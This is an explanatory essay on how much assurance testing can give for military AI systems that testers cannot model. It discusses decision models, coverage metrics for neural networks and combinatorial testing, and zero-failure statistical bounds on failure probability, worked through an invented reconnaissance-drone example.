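# Stating how much assurance testing can give for military AI whose decision-making cannot be modelled

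## What do testers lose when a system's decision-making cannot be modelled?

Test and evaluation means trying a system under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. Armed forces do it before they buy equipment in quantity, and often again after they modify it. They want assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. For a rifle or a truck, engineers have established methods for using a limited set of trials to predict performance over years of use. Those methods work less well for equipment that contains artificial intelligence, such as a drone that picks out vehicles in its camera picture or a ground robot that chooses its own route. Testers often cannot tell what in the surroundings makes such a system decide as it does. They then have to work out how strong a claim their tests support,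 and how to explain it to the people who decide whether to field the system.

In the United States, testing has two main phases. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system. Its aim, according to the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, is to ensure that the system can meet its design requirements. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, say developmental testers find out how the system behaves, find out why it misbehaves, and certify that it has reached some interim goal. Each job needs its own measurements, much as a doctor orders different blood tests for a check-up and for a diagnosis.

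In operational testing, the troops who will use a system try it on the missions they will use it for. This testing can be fairly small because it rests on the assumption that developmental testers have already established the system's performance across the intended conditions. Tate and Sparrow give the example of fighter aircraft, which usually fly one against one, two against two and two against four in these tests.

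Under the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first run, until initial operational testing is complete. The final decision to go further must also wait until the Pentagon's director of operational testing has reported to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional committees named in the Code have received the report. The director's office evaluates the test results independently of the programme buying the weapon, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a review by Congress's audit office.

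People other than officials also use test results. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, point out that developers want to locate flaws, leaders want to know whether the system justifies its cost by working well in enough of the places where it needs to, and users want to know when they can safely rely on it. A bare pass or fail serves none of them well, because they need to know where the system does better or worse, including in places where nobody has tried it.

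### How a few tests stand for many

A system's operational space is the full range of situations it is expected to meet in use. For almost any real system, this space is too big to test in full. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a car tyre. Testing it only on dry, straight, smooth asphalt would not be enough, because drivers also meet curves, water, ice, other paving and a range of temperatures, but nobody could try every combination. Tyre engineers have a strong physical understanding of which of these factors matter and how performance varies with them, so they can test a modest number of combinations and use statistics to estimate performance in the rest. Statisticians call this way of choosing combinations "design of experiments".

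Aircraft testing is the clearest example of how physics helps testers. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Aerodynamics lets engineers predict the edges of that envelope before the first flight. Test pilots then fly points near the predicted edges. If the aircraft behaves as predicted, engineers infer that it is safe between those points and would fail beyond them, without testing every point in between or flying the aircraft until something breaks.

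The theory identifies the factors that drive the aircraft's behaviour and gives testers a reason to expect no surprises between one test point and the next. Porter and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imprecise measurement, untidy test execution and unrecorded factors. Established statistical methods can handle that kind of uncertainty, but not the possibility that testers varied the wrong factors altogether.

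Tate and Sparrow set out when the method can be trusted to work. Testers must know which parameters are important, and there must not be too many of them. Performance must change smoothly between the test points, except where testers know roughly in advance that it will change sharply. They argue that these conditions will generally not all hold for autonomous systems.

### The argument of the 2020 report

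The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, published *Trustworthy Autonomy* for military testers in May 2020. *Trustworthy Autonomy* counts anything as autonomous or AI-enabled if it makes decisions within a specific task using information about its environment. To give assurance across an operational space, the paper argues, testers can either try every situation in it or try some and generalise to the rest.

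Testers cannot try every situation for most systems of interest, because weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces all vary in combination. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible combinations easily in the billions to trillions. A test range running one trial a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to complete a billion trials.

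The remaining option is to generalise, and Porter and colleagues hold that valid generalisation is impossible without a model. Predicting how a system will behave in an untried situation requires some understanding of what changes the outcome. That understanding may be a set of equations or a rule of thumb, and it need not be true in every detail as long as its predictions are useful. For a machine that makes decisions, testers need a decision model, which is a tested account of which information drives the system's decisions and how, good enough to predict its behaviour in untried conditions.

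The less testers understand about how a system makes decisions, the less far they can validly generalise from tested situations to untested ones, and the more data they need to reach a given level of confidence. If they have a good model of its decision-making, a handful of trials can support conclusions about a whole region of the operational space. If the model is poor, each trial supports conclusions about little more than the situations most similar to it, and testers may not even know which situations those are.

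Whether testers can model a machine's decisions has little to do with how dangerous or independent it is. Porter and colleagues compare a pressure-activated landmine with a sentinel robot that shoots enemies who come too close. The two perform much the same task, but everyone knows what sets off the mine, so nobody needs a trial to learn that it cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one. Until testers know how the robot tells them apart and judges distance, they have little basis for predicting what it will do in a new place. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) puts anti-lock brakes at the easy end of the range. They decide whether to pump by comparing an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, so systems like them pose no new problem for testers.

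Porter and colleagues argue that human operators never caused this problem, even though nobody can read a pilot's mind, because we have fairly strong models of human decision-making, which we call common sense. Common sense applies roughly from one person to the next, much as aerodynamics applies from one aircraft to the next. Testers and users have no grounds to assume that it also applies to a machine, or that an account of one machine's decisions will fit another's.

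A self-driving car illustrates the problem. In many parts of the world, the ground rises at the edge of the road to form a kerb, a pavement or a bank of earth. A car trained and tested in such places may learn to detect the rise, and it will appear to detect the edge of the road perfectly well. At a cliff, where there is no rise, the car would fail to detect the edge and drive off.

Suppose conscientious testers had varied the speed, light, weather and road surface, but always used roads with raised edges. Two decision models would fit their results equally well: one in which the car detects road edges, and one in which it detects rises in the ground. The models predict the same behaviour in every trial but different behaviour at the cliff. A thousand more trials on similar roads would give a more precise success rate for roads with raised edges, but wouldn't show which model was right. A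 single trial beside a drop, with the car restrained, would show this, but testers would know to run it only if they already suspected that the car was responding to elevation.

Testers tend to call such a surprise a discontinuity, a sudden change in behaviour at some point in the operational space. Porter and colleagues think this is a misdescription, because the car treats the cliff as it has treated all other ground, and it is the testers' model of the car that has failed. They therefore advise testers to look for behaviour the model failed to predict, not only behaviour they dislike. An unexpected success should lower confidence in the model as much as an unexpected failure does. Commanders can plan around a fault they can foresee, for example by keeping a car in town if they know it needs a kerb.

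A variant of the example shows how a decision model helps testers. Suppose they learn that a car uses painted lines to find the edge of the road. They can conclude without further trials that it will fail on a dirt track, and if it needs to drive on dirt tracks, they can send it back for redesign.

The Pentagon's current guidance gives the example of a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but may only be stopping whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The guidance lists unknown performance in untested situations among the risks of such components, and adds that there may be no underlying physics model that could consistently predict their outputs.

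### Three ways a decision model can be missing

The most familiar case is the neural network that nobody can explain. Instead of writing rules for it to follow, its developers adjust a very large number of numerical weights until its answers on a set of training examples are good enough. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, compare the result to an intuition or a hunch, because there is no procedural logic between input and output for an engineer to trace. Developers know little more than testers about how the network reaches its decisions. Following the code line by line yields only weighted sums, and the designers' intentions are a poor guide because the patterns the network relies on depend on its training data.

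Sometimes the developer knows how a system makes decisions but withholds that knowledge from testers. Porter and colleagues report that programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. These programmes also refused to let testers instrument the systems, to protect their algorithms, so the testers could not work out the answer from data either. Tate and Sparrow had warned two years earlier that a vendor might regard such instruments as an attempt to acquire intellectual property outside the contract. A system that its developer fully understands can therefore be a black box to the government's testers, who see its inputs and outputs but cannot explain or inspect the process between them.

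The remaining case is easier to overlook because testers can read and understand each of the explicit rules that govern the system. Programmers can write so many rules for particular situations that nobody can summarise the system's overall behaviour. Testers must then check whether the rules cover the whole operational space, and Porter and colleagues warn that this quickly exceeds human ability as complexity rises. The Department of Defense likewise notes that large, complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively, even without machine learning. Replacing a neural network with conventional code therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

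The cases need different remedies. A better contract could give testers access to a withheld design, but it would not help with a network that its own makers cannot explain. A rulebook that testers can already read needs analysis. The cases can also occur together. A vehicle might use a neural network for vision, bought from a supplier who will not discuss it, and pass the network's output to a route planner that contains several thousand hand-written rules.

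### An honest assessment, or a way round

Porter and colleagues write that if developers build systems in these ways, testers can either give an "honest assessment" of how much assurance a given budget will buy or find a way to overcome the problem. They do not explain how to produce the honest assessment. They focus on the second option and propose that testers obtain, verify, validate and accredit a model of how the system decides.

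How testers obtain the model depends on the design. For a system of explicit rules, they examine the designers' choices. For a neural network, they feed in many inputs and map how the outputs respond. Where a system consists of several modules that pass intelligible information to one another, they can follow that information through the chain, then inject artificial inputs into single modules and into progressively longer runs of them. (How far present explanation methods and data rights make any of this possible is a separate matter.)

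Porter and colleagues recommend quickly checking whether the uncovered strategy could work at all before going further. An accurate decision model can describe a strategy that could not. In their example, "the car looks for a rise in the ground" would be a correct description of the car and reason enough to stop.

To verify the model, testers derive predictions from it and compare them with what the system does. To validate it, they check that the predictions hold up in realistic conditions. In practice, testers do both together in repeated cycles. Simulation cheaply covers a wide range of conditions and supports a limited clearance for live trials, which then check both the decision model and the simulation. When the system does something the model did not predict, and testers have ruled out faults such as a broken sensor, they revise the model and repeat the process. Accrediting the model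 means formally accepting it for a specific use. The use matters because a tester who wants to interpolate between results needs a more detailed model than a soldier who must decide on the spot whether to switch the system on.

With an accredited model, testers are again in a position similar to that of the aircraft engineers. They know which factors to vary and have grounds for inferring what happens between the points they try. They still have to test, because the system can carry out a sensible strategy badly.

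Porter and colleagues regard all this as close to compulsory. They claim that without a decision model, the only alternatives are to test exhaustively, which they call functionally impossible, or to accept an unknown amount of risk. They predict that accepting unknown risk will kill service members if it becomes general practice, and they do not recommend it. For systems that are hard to certify, however, they suggest fielding them for the least risky tasks first, under supervision.

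This claim is stricter than the choice they offered a few pages earlier. An honest assessment of assurance is worth commissioning only if testers can say something definite about the risk while they still lack a model of how the system decides. If the risk is unknown, the assessment could contain only the trial results. Its value therefore depends largely on whether tests drawn at random from the conditions of use can set an upper bound on the risk without such a model.

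## Why can testers not claim full coverage?

Testers cannot try every situation a system will meet, and a reader could easily misread "95% coverage" in a test report as meaning that they have checked nearly everything. Coverage is the share of the operational space, or of a stand-in for it, that the tests have exercised. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes it as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. Under the guidebook, testing is adequate when the sample of conditions is comprehensive and thorough. Repeating the same conditions gives some data on how variable the system is, but does not show how it behaves across the rest of the space.

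Testers can calculate a coverage percentage only if they know the total they are measuring against. For most military systems nobody can list every situation, so testers count something they can list, such as lines of code, neurons or pairs of weather conditions. How much assurance a 100% score gives depends on what they counted.

### How the combinations multiply

The guidebook lists ten weather factors, such as temperature, precipitation and sun angle; eight terrain factors, such as vegetation and snow; and seven sources of background clutter, from wildlife to radio traffic. Even if testers allow each factor only two settings, such as warm or cold, the 25 factors give 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, combinations.

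That total leaves out anything the enemy does. Adding five yes-or-no questions about the threat, such as whether the enemy is jamming or using decoys, multiplies it by 32, to about 1.07 billion. If testers instead give each of the original 25 factors three settings, the total is 3²⁵, about 847 billion, and a single yes-or-no question about the threat doubles it to 1.7 trillion. A modest list of factors with two or three settings each is therefore enough to reach the guidebook's "billions to trillions".

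The product is too large in that it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as deep snow in great heat. But it also leaves out many possibilities, because two or three settings describe temperature only crudely and the guidebook counts differences in number, distance and timing as further inputs. The total therefore depends on how finely testers divide each factor. A million different trials would cover about 0.1% of 1.07 billion combinations but about 0.0001% of 847 billion, although the trials could be much the same in both cases.

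### Lines of code

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that have run at least once during testing. It is useful for a system with thousands of hand-written rules, because a low score prompts testers to find the rules that no trial has triggered. But even when every line has run, the rules may still be wrong, because a line that worked with one set of values can fail with another, and two rules that each worked alone can conflict.

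Code coverage is close to worthless for a neural network. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports an experiment on fifteen networks with jobs such as recognising digits, steering a car and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code lines for every network. Each input goes through the same weighted sums, and differences in behaviour come from the numbers in them, which line coverage does not measure. The car that needs a kerb to find the edge of the road would probably reach full line coverage after its first short drive. The Department of Defense calls code coverage an important metric for software components but cautions that it does not necessarily show whether the whole system has been tested adequately.

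### Neurons

*DeepXplore* proposed instead counting neurons, the small units that each compute one of a network's weighted sums. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The same ten inputs that ran all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons. The idea was that different neurons respond to different features, so a test suite that activates more neurons tests more of what the network has learned. There was some evidence for this. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit activated an average of 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

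The tester chooses the activation threshold above which a neuron counts as covered, and this choice can greatly change the coverage score. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. The same tests cover four of them (67%) with a threshold of zero, but only one (17%) with a threshold of 0.75.

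A full score shows that each neuron has exceeded the threshold at some point, but not that the network's answers were right or that testers have tried the neurons in the combinations that will occur in use. *DeepXplore* reports that the standard test set for three detectors of malicious PDF files reached 100% neuron coverage. When the *DeepXplore* program slightly altered 2,000 of those files, it still found between 789 and 1,253 inputs per detector on which the detectors disagreed, so at least one detector was wrong about each of those inputs.

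Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more faults. They took two algorithms that search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong, and modified the algorithms to activate more neurons as well. The modified algorithms generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The team concluded that raising neuron coverage is a poor goal for a test generator, but not that the measure is useless. They noted that researchers have similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary software.

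These faults were deliberate alterations of pixels, which are very different from real-world conditions such as fog or a missing kerb. The early evidence for neuron coverage has the same weakness. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), test suites with high coverage had probably found faults because their generators were searching for adversarial inputs, not because of the coverage itself. Aghababaeyan et al. (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, likewise argue that a measure's sensitivity to artificial inputs does not show that it tracks faults on natural ones.

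Researchers have since proposed many refinements, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) tabulates. One of the most prominent, NeuraL Coverage, drops the threshold and scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this creates other problems. The score has no maximum, so testers cannot reach 100% and have no natural point at which to stop. The score can also fall when testers add tests. If two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that reordering could lower the score by up to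 10.42%.

They also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found. A suite made up entirely of extreme cases may expose many faults but leave most ordinary situations untested, so a weak correlation with faults does not prove that a measure captures coverage poorly. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it does not help an official who wants to treat a high score as evidence that few faults remain.

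The newest results concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that contained only harmless noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage, which suggests that coverage rises because inputs are new and hardly at all because they expose mistakes. The coverage measures were better at measuring variety, ranking test suites correctly in 26 of 33 set-ups when the suites differed in how widely their inputs were spread, and in 30 of 33 when they differed in the range of categories. A high score could still mislead, because in the smallest model coverage approached 100% on suites with little variety.

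Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the creation of new tests. Random changes to sentences produced 1,589 error-causing inputs out of 10,000. Guidance from the original neuron coverage measure raised this only to 1,604. Guidance from three measures together raised it to 2,045, 29% more than random changes, but took more computing time. The scores are therefore of some use to a team looking for faults. However, they all require access to the outputs of individual neurons, which a vendor that withholds its design from government testers will usually withhold too.

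### Combinations of named factors

Combinatorial testing does not need such access. Testers list the factors they think matter, choose a few values for each, and make sure every combination of two values, or three, or more, appears in at least one trial. This takes fewer trials than testing every possible combination of all the factors, because a single trial covers many pairs at once.

Take a ground robot and four factors with two values each. There are 16 full combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the factors, and each choice has four pairs of values, so testers have 24 pairs to cover. Five trials are enough:

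| Trial | Light | Weather | Surface | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Rain | Paved | Yes |
| 2 | Day | Dry | Dirt | No |
| 3 | Night | Rain | Dirt | No |
| 4 | Night | Dry | Paved | No |
| 5 | Night | Dry | Dirt | Yes |

In the light and weather columns, trial 1 has day with rain, trial 2 has day with dry weather, trial 3 has night with rain, and trials 4 and 5 have night with dry weather. For each of the other five pairs of columns, every combination also appears in at least one trial. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array.

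As the number of factors grows, pairwise testing needs a smaller share of the possible combinations. The guidebook's 25 weather, terrain and clutter factors, at two settings each, have 33.6 million combinations, but eight trials can cover every pair of values. Testers could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after running only those eight. In the first trial, every factor takes its first value. In the other seven, each factor takes its second value exactly four times. There are 35 ways to pick four trials out of seven, so each of the 25 factors can have a different set of four. Any two factors share at least one trial in which both take their second value, because four plus four is more than seven. Because their sets differ, each factor also has a trial in which it takes its second value and the other does not. Together with the first trial, this gives all four pairs.

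The small table shows what such a score leaves out. Its five trials contain all 24 pairs, but only 20 of the 32 possible combinations of three values and 5 of the 16 full combinations. The same trials therefore give 100%, 62.5% or 31% coverage, depending on whether the testers count pairs, combinations of three or full combinations. If the robot's camera failed to pick out people at night on a wet, reflective road, the robot would still pass all five trials, because none of them combines night, rain and people.

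Whether that matters depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary of research the US standards agency began in 1999, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that roughly 40% of the failures in a web server involved only one parameter value, another 30% involved two, and almost 90% involved three or fewer. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that nobody has found a failure that involved more than six. If no failure involves more than a certain number of factors, testing every combination of that many is in a sense as good as exhaustive testing. NIST states this condition itself and says there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

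The rule that a handful of factors explain each failure comes from conventional software. A plausible reason for it is that programmers write conditions, which seldom refer to more than a few variables. A neural network contains no such conditions. A vision network, for example, computes its output from thousands of pixel values together, so testers have no similar reason to expect the rule to hold.

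More basically, combinatorial testing covers only the factors on the list. The designers of a web server know the list because they defined the inputs, but testers of a network that processes images make up the list from what a person would consider important. The vehicle described earlier, which stops for a certain shade of red and not for stop signs, would pass every combination of light, weather and the presence of a sign if the signs were the only red objects in the trials. Testers could report 100% coverage at every level, because "other red objects in view" was not on the list.

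### Comparing one dataset with another

Testers can also apply combinatorial coverage to existing data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) use set difference combinatorial coverage, which is the number of combinations that appear in one dataset but not in another, divided by the number in the first. If a field log contains all four pairings of day or night with dry or rain, and the training images contain every pairing except night with rain, the score is one quarter. Zero, the best score, means the training data contain every listed combination found in the field log. The calculation does not involve the model, which suits governments that buy models without full rights to inspect them.

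Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether the digit contained a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and which of 25 regions it fell into on a map of overall appearance made with the help of a second network. They then separated test images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in the upright images from those with at least one new pair. At 15 degrees, the network classified 96% of the first group correctly and 81% of the second. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. Checking for new pairs therefore identified harder images without access to the network being tested.

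Coverage is much worse at identifying safe images. At 45 degrees, the network got about half the images wrong even when every pair was familiar, and at 90 degrees it got 79% of them wrong. A tester who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the training data had prepared the network for those images.

The team also reports that the relation between coverage and error disappeared in early trials without the appearance map, because the remaining factors hardly change when an image is rotated. This is a small example of the problem of the unlisted factor. Cody and colleagues knew they needed a factor sensitive to rotation because they had rotated the images themselves, but testers of a fielded black box do not know which changes their own factors fail to capture.

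Cody and colleagues present their results as a refutation of *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, which found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. But that paper criticized measures of activity inside the network, while their own measure counts properties of the data. They make a good case for data coverage but don't answer most of the case against neuron coverage.

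The comparison has a further weakness in military use because it needs a sample of field conditions. The Department of Defense acknowledges that representative data are difficult to obtain, especially for combat against foreign adversaries. The measure also records only whether a combination is present, so one photograph taken at night in rain counts as much towards coverage as ten thousand.

Low coverage scores are generally more useful than high ones. If the data contain no images of people at night in rain, testers know what to collect before they pay for a live trial. In a second experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on digits at one angle with another trained on digits at three. The number of test images with unfamiliar pairs fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and accuracy on the rest rose from 75% to 85%, though the second network also had a third more training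 images. The Pentagon's operational test office has funded work on a tool of this kind, the Coverage of Data Explorer, which appears in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

Measures of the network's internals can also help by showing engineers which parts the tests have left idle. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) built a program that reports several of these measures side by side, described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that such measures give more assurance when testers combine them with ones that do not depend on the network's structure. It is hard to say how much more, and Sahu and Carlan, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, found no indication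 yet of how measures such as scenario coverage help detect or reduce faults in machine-learning components.

### "Comprehensive system-level testing"

The guidebook says that components no physical model can predict require "comprehensive system-level testing to characterize their performance". If "comprehensive" means every combination of conditions, testers cannot do this on a range.

Simulation speeds up testing. A thousand simulators that each finished one run every second would get through a billion combinations in under twelve days, but would need about 32 years for a trillion. Even finishing every run would not give full coverage, because a simulator contains only the factors its builders put into it. If they gave every simulated road a raised edge, the car from the previous section would drive faultlessly through all billion runs. One run per combination may not be enough either.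 Cody and colleagues point out that the faults of learned systems may not be reproducible, so the system could handle a combination correctly once and fail on it the next time. Each repetition of the grid takes as many runs as the first.

The guidebook's detailed advice suggests a more modest meaning. It recommends designed experiments to get the most information from few trials, simulation to explore widely, and a small number of live tests to check the simulation. It also recommends surrogate models, which are simplified statistical descriptions fitted to the simulation's results, to predict its output quickly. All of this is feasible and most of it is sensible, but it still requires testers to generalise from some conditions to others, which they hoped to avoid through comprehensive testing. Surrogate models in particular depend on the system behaving smoothly between test points, which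 testers cannot assume of a black box.

In practice, "comprehensive" testing can only mean testing a large sample that is well spread over the factors testers have thought of. The guidebook nearly concedes this when it says that testers can measure the uncertainties of a machine-learning component only statistically, through extensive testing. The strength of the resulting claim depends on how testers drew the sample and how many trials it contains, which a coverage percentage doesn't show.

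## How much confidence does a given number of tests support?

Testers can put an upper bound on a system's failure probability without knowing how the system makes decisions. They draw tasks at random from the operational profile, which describes how often the system will meet each kind of situation in use. The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on one task drawn this way.

If a system fails each trial with probability p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of trials has a 37% chance of getting through 100 without a failure, but slightly less than a 5% chance of getting through 299. If a system does get through 299, testers can claim that its failure probability is at most 1%, because a worse system would do so less than one time in twenty.

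To make such a claim with confidence C, testers need enough clean trials to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Rounding up, testers need 59 clean trials to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The number is roughly 3/p, where p is the ceiling on the failure probability, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. Lowering the ceiling tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level adds fewer. For a ceiling of 1%, testers need 230 clean trials at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, uses the same rule with miles in place of trials.

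The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If testers applied the rule to many systems, the true failure rate would be at or below the ceiling at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of failing on fewer than 1% of tasks. To claim that, testers would also need to judge how likely a low failure rate was before the trials began.

The formula does not depend on the number of possible situations. If 299 random trials produce no failures, they support the same claim whether the system could face a billion situations or a trillion, even though the trials cover almost none of them.

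### A drone with 300 trials

In an invented example, a reconnaissance drone photographs vehicles and labels each one military or civilian. Its testers cannot see how it decides. They draw 300 vehicles from the operational profile and fly a live trial on each, counting a wrong label as a failure.

If the drone makes no mistakes, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 1%. If it makes some, they look for the value of p at which so few failures, or fewer, would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For k failures in n trials, they solve

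Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. One failure in 300 gives a ceiling of about 1.6%, and two give about 2.1%. With two failures the drone has been wrong 0.67% of the time, so the ceiling is about three times the observed rate. The gap reflects how little two events reveal about a rate.

The same equation shows how many trials a team should plan if it expects some failures. At 95% confidence the totals are:

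| Ceiling on failure probability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Testers have to fix the number of trials beforehand and count every one. A drone that fails on exactly 1% of vehicles has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the team can start again after each failure and report only the successful run, the chance of passing within ten attempts is 40%.

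The ceiling also applies per label, not per sortie. If the drone labels 40 vehicles on each sortie and mislabels 1% of them, with each error independent of the others, it makes at least one mistake on 33% of sorties. A commander who hears "99% reliable" may well expect mistakes on fewer sorties than that.

### What the missing decision model costs

Suppose the 300 trials covered ten kinds of terrain equally, with 30 vehicles on each. If the testers had a decision model showing that the background plays no part in the label, they could pool all 300 results and claim a ceiling of 1% on every terrain. Without one, they have no grounds for using results from desert to predict results in snow. For a claim about snow they have only 30 trials, and 30 clean trials support a ceiling of only 9.5%. Getting each terrain down to 1% would take 299 trials on each, or 2,990 altogether. In this example, then,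 the missing model multiplies the number of trials by ten. (What those trials cost in money and range time is a separate question.)

The pooled result is still true as an average. But a drone that mislabels 9% of vehicles in snow, and none anywhere else, could have an average failure probability of 0.9%, within the 1% ceiling. It would also have about a 6% chance of passing all 300 trials. A unit that fought only in snow would face the full 9% error rate.

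If the failure probability averaged over the operational profile is at most p, the failure probability in a condition that makes up a share s of the profile is at most p/s. When p is 1%, the limit is 10% for a condition that makes up a tenth of the profile and 20% for one that makes up a twentieth. In a condition that makes up a hundredth or less, the drone could fail every time.

This calculation covers every condition at once, including those nobody thought to list, but that may help little. If cliff edges make up one in a thousand of the road edges that the self-driving car that looks for a rise in the ground will meet, the car could drive off every cliff and still have a failure rate below a 1% ceiling.

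### The assumptions, and what war does to them

The rule holds only if the trials come from the operational profile, their outcomes are independent, testers score them correctly, and the system stays the same afterwards. Civilian testers also struggle to meet these conditions, but war makes each one harder to meet.

The operational profile is a problem even without an enemy. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use if testers want to predict reliability from them. They cite industrial projects that managed this, but knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Military testers usually face this problem, because they work on a test range and have no data from the next war. The designed experiments that the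 Pentagon's guidebook recommends don't follow the operational profile either, so testers would have to reweight the results to match it before claiming an average.

Porter and colleagues consider recordings from real missions a reasonable source of test inputs for a system that only classifies what its sensors pick up. Such recordings would suit a drone that labels whatever passes beneath it, but not one that can fly round for a better view, because they cannot show what the drone would have seen from there.

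An adversary can weaken the assurance from testing more than missing data can, because an adversary can change the profile deliberately. Snow may also be more common than the profile assumed, but an enemy can choose changes that exploit the drone's weaknesses. Suppose the drone always mislabels vehicles under a certain kind of netting, and these make up 0.5% of the vehicles in the profile. Its failure probability is at least 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of meeting no such vehicle in 300 trials. If the enemy notices the weakness and puts this netting over 40% of the vehicles the drone meets, the drone's failure probability rises to at least 40%. The testers' calculation, though correct, applies only to the original mix of vehicles.

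Porter and colleagues describe exploitation as a never-ending contest and advise against testing only for a fixed list of enemy tricks. They suggest that testers estimate how quickly adversaries can develop new exploits and how quickly their own side can counter them. This is sensible advice, but comparing those speeds does not restore the upper limit on the failure probability.

Independence fails when trials share something that affects the result. If the drone photographed its 300 vehicles on 30 sorties, ten vehicles at a time, each group shared the same light, haze and camera settings. In the extreme case, where the labels on each sortie are either all right or all wrong, the testers have only 30 independent results and the ceiling is 9.5%. Most real cases fall between that and the 1% ceiling for 300 independent results. The same problem arises when testers give a language model many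 variants of one prompt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles it by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a system fails again on the run after a failure. In combat, a shared condition such as smoke over a whole valley could deprive a commander of every drone there on the same afternoon.

To score a trial, someone has to know what the vehicle was. On a test range this is easy because the testers parked it there. In war the vehicle may have driven away, or the only evidence about it may be the drone's own picture. If scorers catch only half of the mistakes, 300 trials with no recorded mistakes give an upper bound of 1% on the rate of recorded mistakes and 2% on the rate of actual ones.

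Scoring is harder still when the system's action changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation, so the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad leave such scoring errors out of their mathematics.

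Each update changes the system. A software fix may remove one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. For the same reason, Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between one significant update and the next. This restriction conflicts with the need to react quickly to an adversary. A team that retrains the drone every month to defeat new camouflage must start counting tests from zero each time, unless it can show that the old results carry over.

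### Is the risk really unknown?

The drone's testers have no decision model and have tried a minute fraction of the possible situations, but they can state with 95% confidence that the drone mislabels at most about 1% of vehicles, averaged over the profile. Porter and colleagues therefore made too strong a general claim in 2020 when they wrote that testers without a decision model can only test exhaustively or accept an unknown amount of risk.

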